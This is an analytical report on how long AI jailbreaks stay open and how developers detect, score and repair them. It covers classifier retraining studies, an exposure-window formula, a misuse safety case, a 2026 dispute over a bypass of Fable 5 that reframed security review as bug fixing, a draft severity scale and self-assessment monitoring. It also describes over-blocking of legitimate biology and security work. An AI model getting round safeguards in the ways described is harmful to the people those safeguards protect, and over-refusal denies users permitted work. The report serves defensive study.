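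VulnCheck's median fell to 120 days in 2025, but attackers may not have become faster. The number of flaws they exploited within 31 days of publication hardly changed, at about 200, while the total number of published flaws grew by 45% in six months. When more flaws are recent, more of the exploited ones will be recent too, so the median can fall even if attackers take just as long to exploit each flaw. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) describes AI as cutting the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours. That may be true of some flaws, but VulnCheck's data do not show it for the typical one.

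Software makers usually release a patch by the time a flaw is publicly listed. Lidestri and Rowe (2022), in *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities*, studied operating-system flaws from 2018 to 2021 and found that the median patch came out one day before the flaw appeared in the US national vulnerability database. When the patch came after the database entry, the median delay was 18 days and the mean was 57.

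Installing patches takes longer. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time for organisations to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends patching within as little as three days in the most dangerous cases. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, found that 35% of the instances of flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities were still open 28 days after CISA listed them, up from 27% a year earlier. Abbasi works for Qualys, which supplied the data and has a commercial interest in automated patching. In the same data, staff closed more instances than ever, which suggests they had not become slower, but the number of instances had grown almost eightfold in four years.

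### Repairing a jailbreak in a hosted model

A developer that hosts its model avoids the installation delay, but it still has to notice the jailbreak and repair it.

Staff must first work out which harmful requests the jailbreak works on and which part of the system let it through. If the cause is a software error, like the one that gave participants in Anthropic's bounty extra tokens, programmers can correct the code. Otherwise, the quickest repair is usually to retrain a classifier. Piet and colleagues explain that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so the model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A developer can update a separate classifier much more often.

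A classifier trained only on the reported prompt may block little else. The developer therefore needs examples that use the same technique with different wording and harmful requests. It mixes these with harmless requests, retrains the classifier and sets the threshold for blocking. It then tests the new version on jailbreaks left out of training, on older jailbreaks that the previous version blocked, and on ordinary traffic to count false alarms. After deployment, it should test the whole live system again, as Anthropic advises.

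In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could repair a safeguard after seeing very few examples of a jailbreak. They used six jailbreak techniques against three models, including GPT-4o, each with a small classifier that screened requests. For each technique, they took one successful jailbreak, had another model write 1,000 imitations of it for different harmful requests, and retrained the classifier on the imitations.

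New attacks that used the same techniques succeeded 99.6% less often on average. Peng and colleagues also tried altered versions of each technique, for example by switching to a different cipher, and these succeeded 93.6% less often. With a classifier trained only on the observed jailbreaks, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

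The experiment was easier for the defenders than a real deployment would be. Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, so no attacker was probing the repaired classifier and adapting to it. They also assumed that the developer could identify successful jailbreaks after the model answered. The results therefore show what a developer can do once it has an example, but they don't include the time it takes to get one.

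Later researchers have automated more of the work. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) needed a median of two training updates to reach its best blocking rate against a new attack, although the slowest case took 38. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six rounds of updates to a classifier in a live service. Its system searched live traffic for failures instead of waiting for reports. The new threats included three jailbreak techniques and three categories of harmful content that the classifier hadn't covered. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) automatically looks for new jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds them to its defences. It selects datasets partly by popularity, so it is best suited to jailbreaks that are already widely known.

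### What a repair leaves open

A retrained classifier makes a jailbreak less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. If an altered jailbreak worked half the time before the repair, a 93.6% reduction leaves a success rate of 3.2%. An attacker would then need about 31 attempts on average, which is feasible for someone who can automate the attempts and spread them over many accounts.

Repairs can also make a safeguard block more harmless requests. All five repair methods that Peng and colleagues tested did so, although the increase was small for the retrained classifier. That increase might be larger in practice, because they trained and tested the classifier on harmless requests from the same collection, and ordinary users will send requests unlike those.

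If a service handles ten million harmless requests a day, a repair that raises the false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points blocks another 10,000 of them daily. Ten such repairs would block 100,000. Many would come from chemists and security researchers, whose legitimate questions look most like misuse. If the developer responds to their complaints by loosening the classifier's threshold, some old jailbreaks may start working again. The developer should therefore retest all repaired jailbreaks in its collection whenever it loosens a classifier, as well as when it tightens one.

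The developer can't apply any of these repairs to copies of a model whose weights it has released. The owner of an unpatched computer has a reason to install a patch, because they are usually the potential victim, but the owner of a downloaded model may be the attacker, who has no reason to replace it with a safer version. The developer can improve its next release, but the old copies stay vulnerable for as long as anyone finds them useful.

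### How often at least one jailbreak is open

For a hosted model, a developer can combine the rate at which attackers find jailbreaks with the time each one lasts. Suppose attackers find λ universal jailbreaks per day on average, and each works for τ days on average, counted from its discovery. A jailbreak found *s* days ago is still open with probability *S*(*s*), which is the height of the survival curve at that age. Adding up the jailbreaks from all past days gives

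expected number open now = λ × (area under the survival curve) = λτ,

since the area under the curve is the mean lifetime. If discoveries are independent and come at random, the number open at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that none is open is e^(−λτ). Therefore

chance that at least one is open = 1 − e^(−λτ).

If attackers find a universal jailbreak every 60 days on average and each works for seven days, λτ (the discovery rate times the lifetime) is 7/60, and the chance that at least one works at any given time is 11%, or about 40 days a year. If each works for 180 days because nobody reports it, λτ is 3 and the chance is 95%. In both cases, the chance that attackers find at least one during the year is over 99%.

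The formula uses only the mean of the jailbreaks' lifetimes, so a few long-lasting jailbreaks can matter more than many short-lived ones. The table keeps the rate at one jailbreak every 60 days and varies how many the developer hears about.

| What happens to the jailbreaks | Mean time open | Share of time at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| People report all of them, and each lasts 7 days | 7 days | 11% |
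| Nobody reports one in ten, and these last 180 days | 24.3 days | 33% |
| As above, but reported ones last no time at all | 18 days | 26% |
| Nobody reports one in ten, but the developer finds and fixes these after 60 days | 12.3 days | 19% |
| Nobody reports any, and each lasts 180 days | 180 days | 95% |

In the second row, a developer that averaged only the reported jailbreaks would get a mean of seven days and think its safeguards were open at most 11% of the time, when the real figure was 33%. Finding the unreported jailbreaks sooner would help more than repairing the reported ones instantly.

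The required repair speed also depends on how much effort attackers put in. At the discovery rate in Anthropic's 2025 public test, 100,000 hours of attacks a year would produce a universal jailbreak about every two weeks. For the safeguards to be broken less than 5% of the time, the developer would have to fix each jailbreak within about 17 hours of its discovery, on average.

The formula assumes that discoveries occur at a constant rate, that discoveries and lifetimes are independent, and that the service has run long enough for openings and repairs to balance. Real discoveries probably cluster, because one new technique can produce several jailbreaks. If jailbreaks are found in groups of three and one repair closes the whole group after seven days, the safeguards are open 4% of the time instead of 11%. But attackers may work much harder just after the release of a more capable model, and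 a yearly average would not show the higher risk in those weeks.

The formula also gives the same weight to a jailbreak known to one careful person and a jailbreak shared by thousands. For ransomware, the number of people using the jailbreak matters a lot. The huge rise in attacks after software disclosures suggests that a flaw can lead to more damage in a short time as public knowledge than in a long time as a secret. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, one capable user may be enough to cause that harm.

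### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

An open jailbreak is dangerous only if someone has time to do harm with it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to account for this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. Theirs is for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count only attempts that take more than two weeks.

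The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. A red team tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many answers each member has obtained as their effort increases. The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the red team's search, and then adds the delay that bans would have caused. This gives an estimate of how much time the safeguards add to a harmful project.

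Suppose a novice using an unguarded model gets *Q* useful answers a day. Getting *r* answers takes *r*/*Q* days, and the safeguards add *E*(*r*) days of jailbreaking. The model assumes that

chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with safeguards = chance of success after *r*/*Q* days without them.

The developer combines this with an estimate of how long novices are willing to keep trying. Suppose ten novices a year make an attempt, and each needs 60 answers and gets two a day. Without safeguards, the project takes 30 days, and 40% persist that long. If the safeguards add 90 days, it takes 120 days, and only 5% persist. If one in ten of those who finish succeeds, the expected number of successes falls from 0.4 a year to 0.05. The developer multiplies that number by the damage each success would do, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

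This improves on reporting hours alone because it takes into account whether the effort would put people off. But the result depends on experts' guesses about how many people would try and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

The estimate must also stay valid after release. In the safety case, the red team keeps working, searches public forums and can buy jailbreaks on black markets. Every 24 hours, the developer retrains its model and classifiers on jailbreaks that the output classifiers catch, people report online or bounty hunters submit. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

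Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month response time arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. Novices need time to use the answers, so the risk takes three months to cross the limit, and a one-month response is fast enough. But the three months depend on the example's parameters, and the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't prompt more people to make an attempt, although a widely publicised one might. The argument doesn't cover released weights, and Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

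The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers a more general procedure, and the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as a way to use such evaluations. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then describes its safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time, and gathers evidence about them, which third parties either collect or check. It also plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so.

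A developer that followed these steps would have to address how long a safeguard stays broken, which robustness claims usually leave out. But the institute's summary sets no interval for reassessment and no maximum repair time. A developer could make its plan easier to check by setting a target for the mean exposure window and later publishing whether it met that target.

### Attackers who stay quiet

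In the safety case, the developer's month begins when it identifies the rising risk, but the simulation's three months begin when the jailbreak appears, so the developer has about two months to notice it. Intruders in computer networks often stay hidden for longer than that. The median intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went undetected for 14 days, but Kutscher gives a median of 122 days for espionage. If a jailbreak stayed hidden for 122 days and the developer then took its full month, the response would come about two months too late.

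This comparison is partly unfair because the safety case is about novices. Its red team is more skilled than they are and searches the same forums and markets, so it should find most of the jailbreaks that novices can get. An expert who keeps a jailbreak private doesn't help novices, and one who sells it risks selling it to the red team. The safety case is therefore reasonable for novices but gives little assurance about a capable group working alone. It would also be weaker for novices if automated search tools let each of them find a private jailbreak.

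Quiet attackers are hard to detect because a successful jailbreak has already got past the live safeguards. The developer mostly sees failed attempts, and an attacker who perfects a prompt on a downloaded model may make very few failed attempts on the hosted service. Retraining a classifier on its own labels doesn't help if it labels a completely new attack as harmless, because it is then trained on the wrong label.

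Piet and colleagues developed a second method, active monitoring, for such attacks. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the harmful request it came with, combines the jailbreak with other known harmful questions, and checks whether the model answers them. Active monitoring caught some new attacks that the retrained classifier had missed, but it missed more jailbreaks overall (4.1% compared with the classifier's 0.2%) when both methods wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests. At that rate, a service with ten million harmless requests a day would have 100,000 false alarms a day, so the developer would have to run active monitoring on a sample or on traffic that already looked suspicious. The method would probably also miss a jailbreak written for one particular question, because the jailbreak wouldn't work on the others.

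A developer can use Bilge and Dumitras's method to measure how long quiet attackers went unnoticed. When it learns of a jailbreak, it can search its stored traffic for earlier uses and date the first one. It can look back only as far as that traffic goes, so with Anthropic's 30-day limit, a jailbreak that had been in use for six months could look 30 days old. Kutscher notes that network defenders have the same problem with malware that stays hidden for nearly 400 days, because organisations typically keep logs for 90. Storing conversations for longer reduces users' privacy. If a developer keeps 30 days of traffic and the earliest use it finds is at that limit, it should record the window as "at least 30 days" and treat it as censored.

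This search still finds only jailbreaks that eventually come to light. To estimate how many don't, a developer could run the covert test described earlier, with testers using unreported jailbreaks sparingly through ordinary accounts. If staff found 12 of 20 jailbreaks within 60 days, the estimated share that stays hidden longer would be about 40%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 64%. The true share could be higher because real attackers may be more careful than the testers.

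## Scoring the severity of jailbreaks, and the dispute over Claude Fable 5

The harm a jailbreak does depends on what it lets an attacker do and how long it keeps working. Software security has a standard score for the severity of a flaw, but AI developers had no equivalent in June 2026. That month, a US government order over a jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, though Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. Within weeks, Anthropic proposed its own severity scale.

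### Scores for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an assessor answers a fixed set of questions. Some are about the attack, such as whether it works over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether the victim has to click something. Others are about the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. A published formula turns the answers into a base score.

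Anyone on the internet can exploit the online shop's missing check without an account. Doing so reveals data but doesn't change any. The flaw scores 7.5 (high) if the assessor considers the exposure of strangers' names and addresses a serious loss of confidentiality, or 5.3 (medium) if they consider the loss limited.

Both scores would be the same whether the shop had forty customers or forty million, and whether or not thieves were already copying the addresses. Organisations can adjust a base score for their own circumstances, but most don't, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*.

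The main criticism of CVSS is that people use it to measure risk. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. That is plausible, because attackers exploit only a small share of flaws and choose them for reasons that the base score doesn't reflect. CISA no longer bases US federal repair requirements on CVSS. It now uses a decision procedure based partly on whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and whether they could automate the attack. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

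### What Anthropic claimed at launch

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, under a program called Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months before the public release. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

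Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and said that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Three days later, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put total testing at "thousands of hours", including work by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff. Even 3,000 hours without a success would be consistent with an average rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

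Other tests at launch covered specific requests. Anthropic reported that one outside partner had sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. (0DIN, with a different catalogue, found 11 known jailbreaks that worked.)

A researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 the week it launched. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and concluded that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public.

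These claims were about universal jailbreaks and openly harmful requests. Anthropic had said that narrower jailbreaks would exist, but it had no agreed way to tell the government how serious a particular jailbreak was.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. Katie Moussouris, who created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, read their unpublished paper and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

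Anthropic also reported that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's concerns centred on such "proofs of concept", citing people familiar with the concerns. Security teams use these demonstrations to understand a flaw, but attackers can also use them as a starting point.

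Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) dates this to Thursday, June 11, while PBS dates it to Friday, June 12. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

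The government's account comes mostly from officials' remarks. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration issued the order reluctantly. Senior officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks.

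An administration official told Axios that the order covered only these models because no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level of capability, and that future models that did would have to go through the government before release. This argument deserves some weight, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a gap in Fable's classifiers could expose abilities that weaker models lack. But a ban on foreign nationals was an odd remedy, since Americans could use the same jailbreaks.

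Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to pull the model. These accounts are compatible with much of what Sacks wrote. Politico reported that Amodei argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow, so Anthropic may have known roughly what the complaint was and declined to withdraw the model over it.

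Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. A standard of "no jailbreak of any kind" would have that effect, because the AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. But the official's standard applied only above a certain level of capability. The government hasn't said what kind of jailbreak would be acceptable above that level.

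### The critics of both sides

Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "simply cartoonish". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Less openness would make it harder to improve robustness claims. A company has a reason not to look for narrow jailbreaks if reporting one can take its product off the market.

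Moussouris argued that the prompts worked because they were legitimate defensive requests. Defenders need a model that can fix a bug, explain why the fix matters and write a test for it, and Moussouris thought that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. Kahn (2026) reported that Moussouris found the bypass easy but judged Fable 5's value to defenders greater than the risk.

More than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the controls, according to Techzine. The size of the group is better evidence of how useful defenders found the models than of how serious the bypass was, because Moussouris was apparently the only outside expert who had read the paper. Anthropic chose to show it to her, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she had ties to both sides.

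Anthropic's critics also had a reasonable argument. The company had warned that Fable 5 could cause "serious damage" without its safeguards, so officials were bound to be alarmed when somebody bypassed one. Sacks had previously accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to shape regulation in its own favour. Security professionals, by contrast, complained that the safeguards blocked too much of their work.

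### What weaker models could reproduce

Anthropic tested whether Amazon's report showed anything attackers couldn't already get elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried on the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write it. The company had already said in its June 12 statement that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

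This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the same technique could do with harder code.

Suppose a large program has 100 flaws. A widely available model can find 20 of them, and a jailbroken Fable 5 can find those 20 and 40 more. If someone picked five of Fable's 60 findings at random, the chance that the weaker model could find all five would be only about 0.3%. A perfect match on a random sample would therefore be strong evidence that the jailbreak added little. But if someone chose five easy flaws to check whether the bypass worked, the weaker model would find all five, and the test would include none of the 40 flaws it can't find.

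Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. This is a sensible way to check a model's answers, but it is poorly suited to finding the limit of what a model can do once its safeguards are bypassed. Anthropic concluded that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". A better test would use unpublished flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, and count how many of them Fable 5 finds with the technique.

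### The repair

Although Anthropic considered the bypass minor, it worked with the government to train a new classifier against it. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how much more often.

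The 99% applies to the technique in Amazon's report and may not hold for other ways of asking for the same help.

The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, it is harder to see why the same department ordered the model offline, though strong safeguards can still have a gap.

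The public could have used the bypass on Fable 5 for a little over three days, from launch to withdrawal, and then went without the model for about 19 days. Withdrawing a hosted model ends exposure faster than any classifier can, but it is by far the most disruptive fix, and a developer would need good evidence of serious harm to choose it.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the extra false alarms support the second part of that prediction. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while adversaries keep working. The Resilient Cyber article gives a minor first-hand example, in which Fable 5 was asked for recent research on jailbreaks and the classifiers passed the question to Opus 4.8.

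### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic expects jailbreaks to keep appearing, and a proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards institute NIST, supports that expectation. As Resilient Cyber describes it, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. It doesn't show how hard the remaining prompts are to find or what they unlock, and a severity scale has to measure both.

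Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | Existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works on | Many different ones | A single vulnerability |
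| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn the technique into an attack | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is public, or easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that anyone can copy may still produce output that only an expert can use. Its capability gain is lower if an expert has to pick the right answers out of many wrong ones.

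The sum of the four scores gives a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has produced a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if nobody can fix it soon. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. Help with a basic database attack that common tutorials already explain is CJS-0.

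On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass in Amazon's report would be CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything it demonstrated. If an official believed that the same request would also reveal flaws that only Mythos can find, they would score it high for capability gain. It would also score high for discoverability, because the request was simple, and perhaps for weaponisation if the manual steps turned out to be easy. The total could put the bypass near the top of the scale.

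The two sides could therefore agree on three of the axes and still reach opposite conclusions. A scale like this might have helped both sides see in June that they needed to test how much Fable 5 could do with the bypass that other models could not, but the scale would not have settled the dispute.

Anthropic's own scale gives the bypass the lowest possible rating, which is also in Anthropic's interest. That is a good reason to have somebody else measure the capability gain, though it doesn't make the scale wrong.

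### What the moving baseline gets right

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell at that time, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner now detects it.

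The CVSS base score for Log4Shell, by contrast, has stayed at 10 out of 10 since 2021. That makes sense for a computer that still runs the faulty software, because an attacker could do as much damage there as ever. A jailbreak score should instead measure the harm that the jailbreak adds, which is small if the attacker could get the same help from a free scanner. Clymer and colleagues' safety case likewise subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

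The baseline also helps defenders, because Anthropic applies it to what Fable 5 may do as well as to jailbreaks. The company aims to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and considers it beneficial to allow searches for those that many models can find. Without such a rule, a developer would keep blocking useful security work long after attackers could do the same work with other tools.

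### What the moving baseline can excuse

A jailbreak's score can fall even if nobody fixes it. Suppose researchers report a CJS-3 jailbreak in January and the developer does nothing. By July, several other models can do what it unlocked, so an assessor scores it CJS-0. A developer that published only current scores would appear to have no serious jailbreaks open, although attackers could have used this one for months while it was dangerous. Developers should publish the original score with its date, and keep it in the record when the score later changes.

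Including other developers' models in the baseline can also let developers excuse each other's weak safeguards. Suppose companies A and B release equally capable models with weak safeguards. When somebody jailbreaks either model, its developer points out that the other company's model can do the same. Each jailbreak scores zero, even though the two releases together have made an attacker's work much easier. Counting another model in the baseline only if it gives the same assistance without a jailbreak would help. Anthropic's comparison for the Amazon report appears to meet that condition, but Anthropic's draft doesn't clearly require it.

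Models that can find the same flaw may also differ in how many attempts they need and what those attempts cost. A model that finds a flaw on the first attempt is much more useful to an attacker than one that finds it on the fiftieth. In Xint's tests on a browser flaw, the cost differed widely between models. Mitchell reports that Anthropic's scale counts a large reduction in expertise, time or resources as a gain. But in its account of the Amazon report, Anthropic said only that other models could produce the same results. It did not say how many attempts they needed or what those attempts cost.

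The baseline depends on the attacker as well. A well-funded group may already have private tools that match a jailbroken model, while a novice may not know how to use the free scanner whose availability supposedly makes the jailbreak harmless. Anthropic gives its highest score for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts. That suits rare, difficult attacks, but it could understate the severity of a jailbreak that turns thousands of novices into competent criminals.

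### What else the scale leaves out

The discoverability score can understate the danger of a jailbreak when attackers keep it secret. A technique that takes months of specialist work scores zero, which is reasonable if only a trusted researcher knows it. If a spy agency did that work, the zero would still lower the jailbreak's overall score, even though a dangerous user already had it. Assessors can raise the final level, but only if they know the agency has the jailbreak.

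The four axes don't include how long a jailbreak has been open or whether anyone is using it, though Anthropic does consider active use when deciding how to respond. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to damage power grids or banks, it promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has published no repair deadlines for the lower levels, so readers can't yet use a CJS level to predict how long a jailbreak will stay open.

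Resilient Cyber's main objection is that the scale ignores where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak matters far more on a model with autonomous access to a company's live systems than on a customer-service chatbot. Critics have long made the same complaint about CVSS, and the remedy would again depend on organisations adjusting the scores themselves, which most never did for software. A developer could make some of these adjustments for them by publishing separate scores for a plain chatbot and for an agent that can run code.

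The author also questions whether AI companies should own a scale that rates their own products, and would prefer an independent body, ideally OWASP, a non-profit security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author helped found that project and so is not a neutral judge, but Anthropic is also a founding member. An outside owner would matter most for scoring capability gain, because a developer can reduce any such score to zero by finding a weaker model that produces the same output.

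In late November 2026, Anthropic was still calling the scale an early draft.

### Fable's safeguards after July

Unlike the June repair, the next major change reduced how much Fable 5 blocked. At launch, the model had blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Biology blocks fell by 85% in August, after Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but gave no figures for how many the classifier missed before and after the change.

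Anthropic was also getting better at detecting misuse that its classifiers had let through. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after it answers, including the type of harm and a priority for human review. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest.

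The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so misuse that both methods miss doesn't lower it. If 1,000 of a million conversations are potentially harmful, the method would flag 780 of those along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so reviewers would depend heavily on the priority ratings. A jailbreak that gets the model to help might also cause it to rate the conversation as harmless.

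Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse of Claude that other methods had not identified. This is a success for the new method, but it also shows that before Anthropic had it, the absence of detected misuse was weak evidence that there was none. The company said in launch week that a review of recent usage had found no sign of successful circumvention, but that finding was limited by the detection methods it had at the time.

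Some conversations were harder to monitor because business customers had arranged for Anthropic not to keep their data. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic began a public test of a system for these customers in November. The system looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

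On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei explained that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The pause had already delayed some launches. Amodei's essay also proposed legislation to slow the development of the most capable models.

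In June, Anthropic called its safeguards robust enough for the general release of a Mythos-class model. The November decision is consistent with that because it concerns more capable models. On the CJS scale, a jailbreak's capability gain rises when the developer's model improves and falls when everyone else's tools catch up. In his explanation, Amodei doesn't say how Anthropic measures the standard or what result would end the pause, so outsiders can't yet check whether the classifiers have met it.
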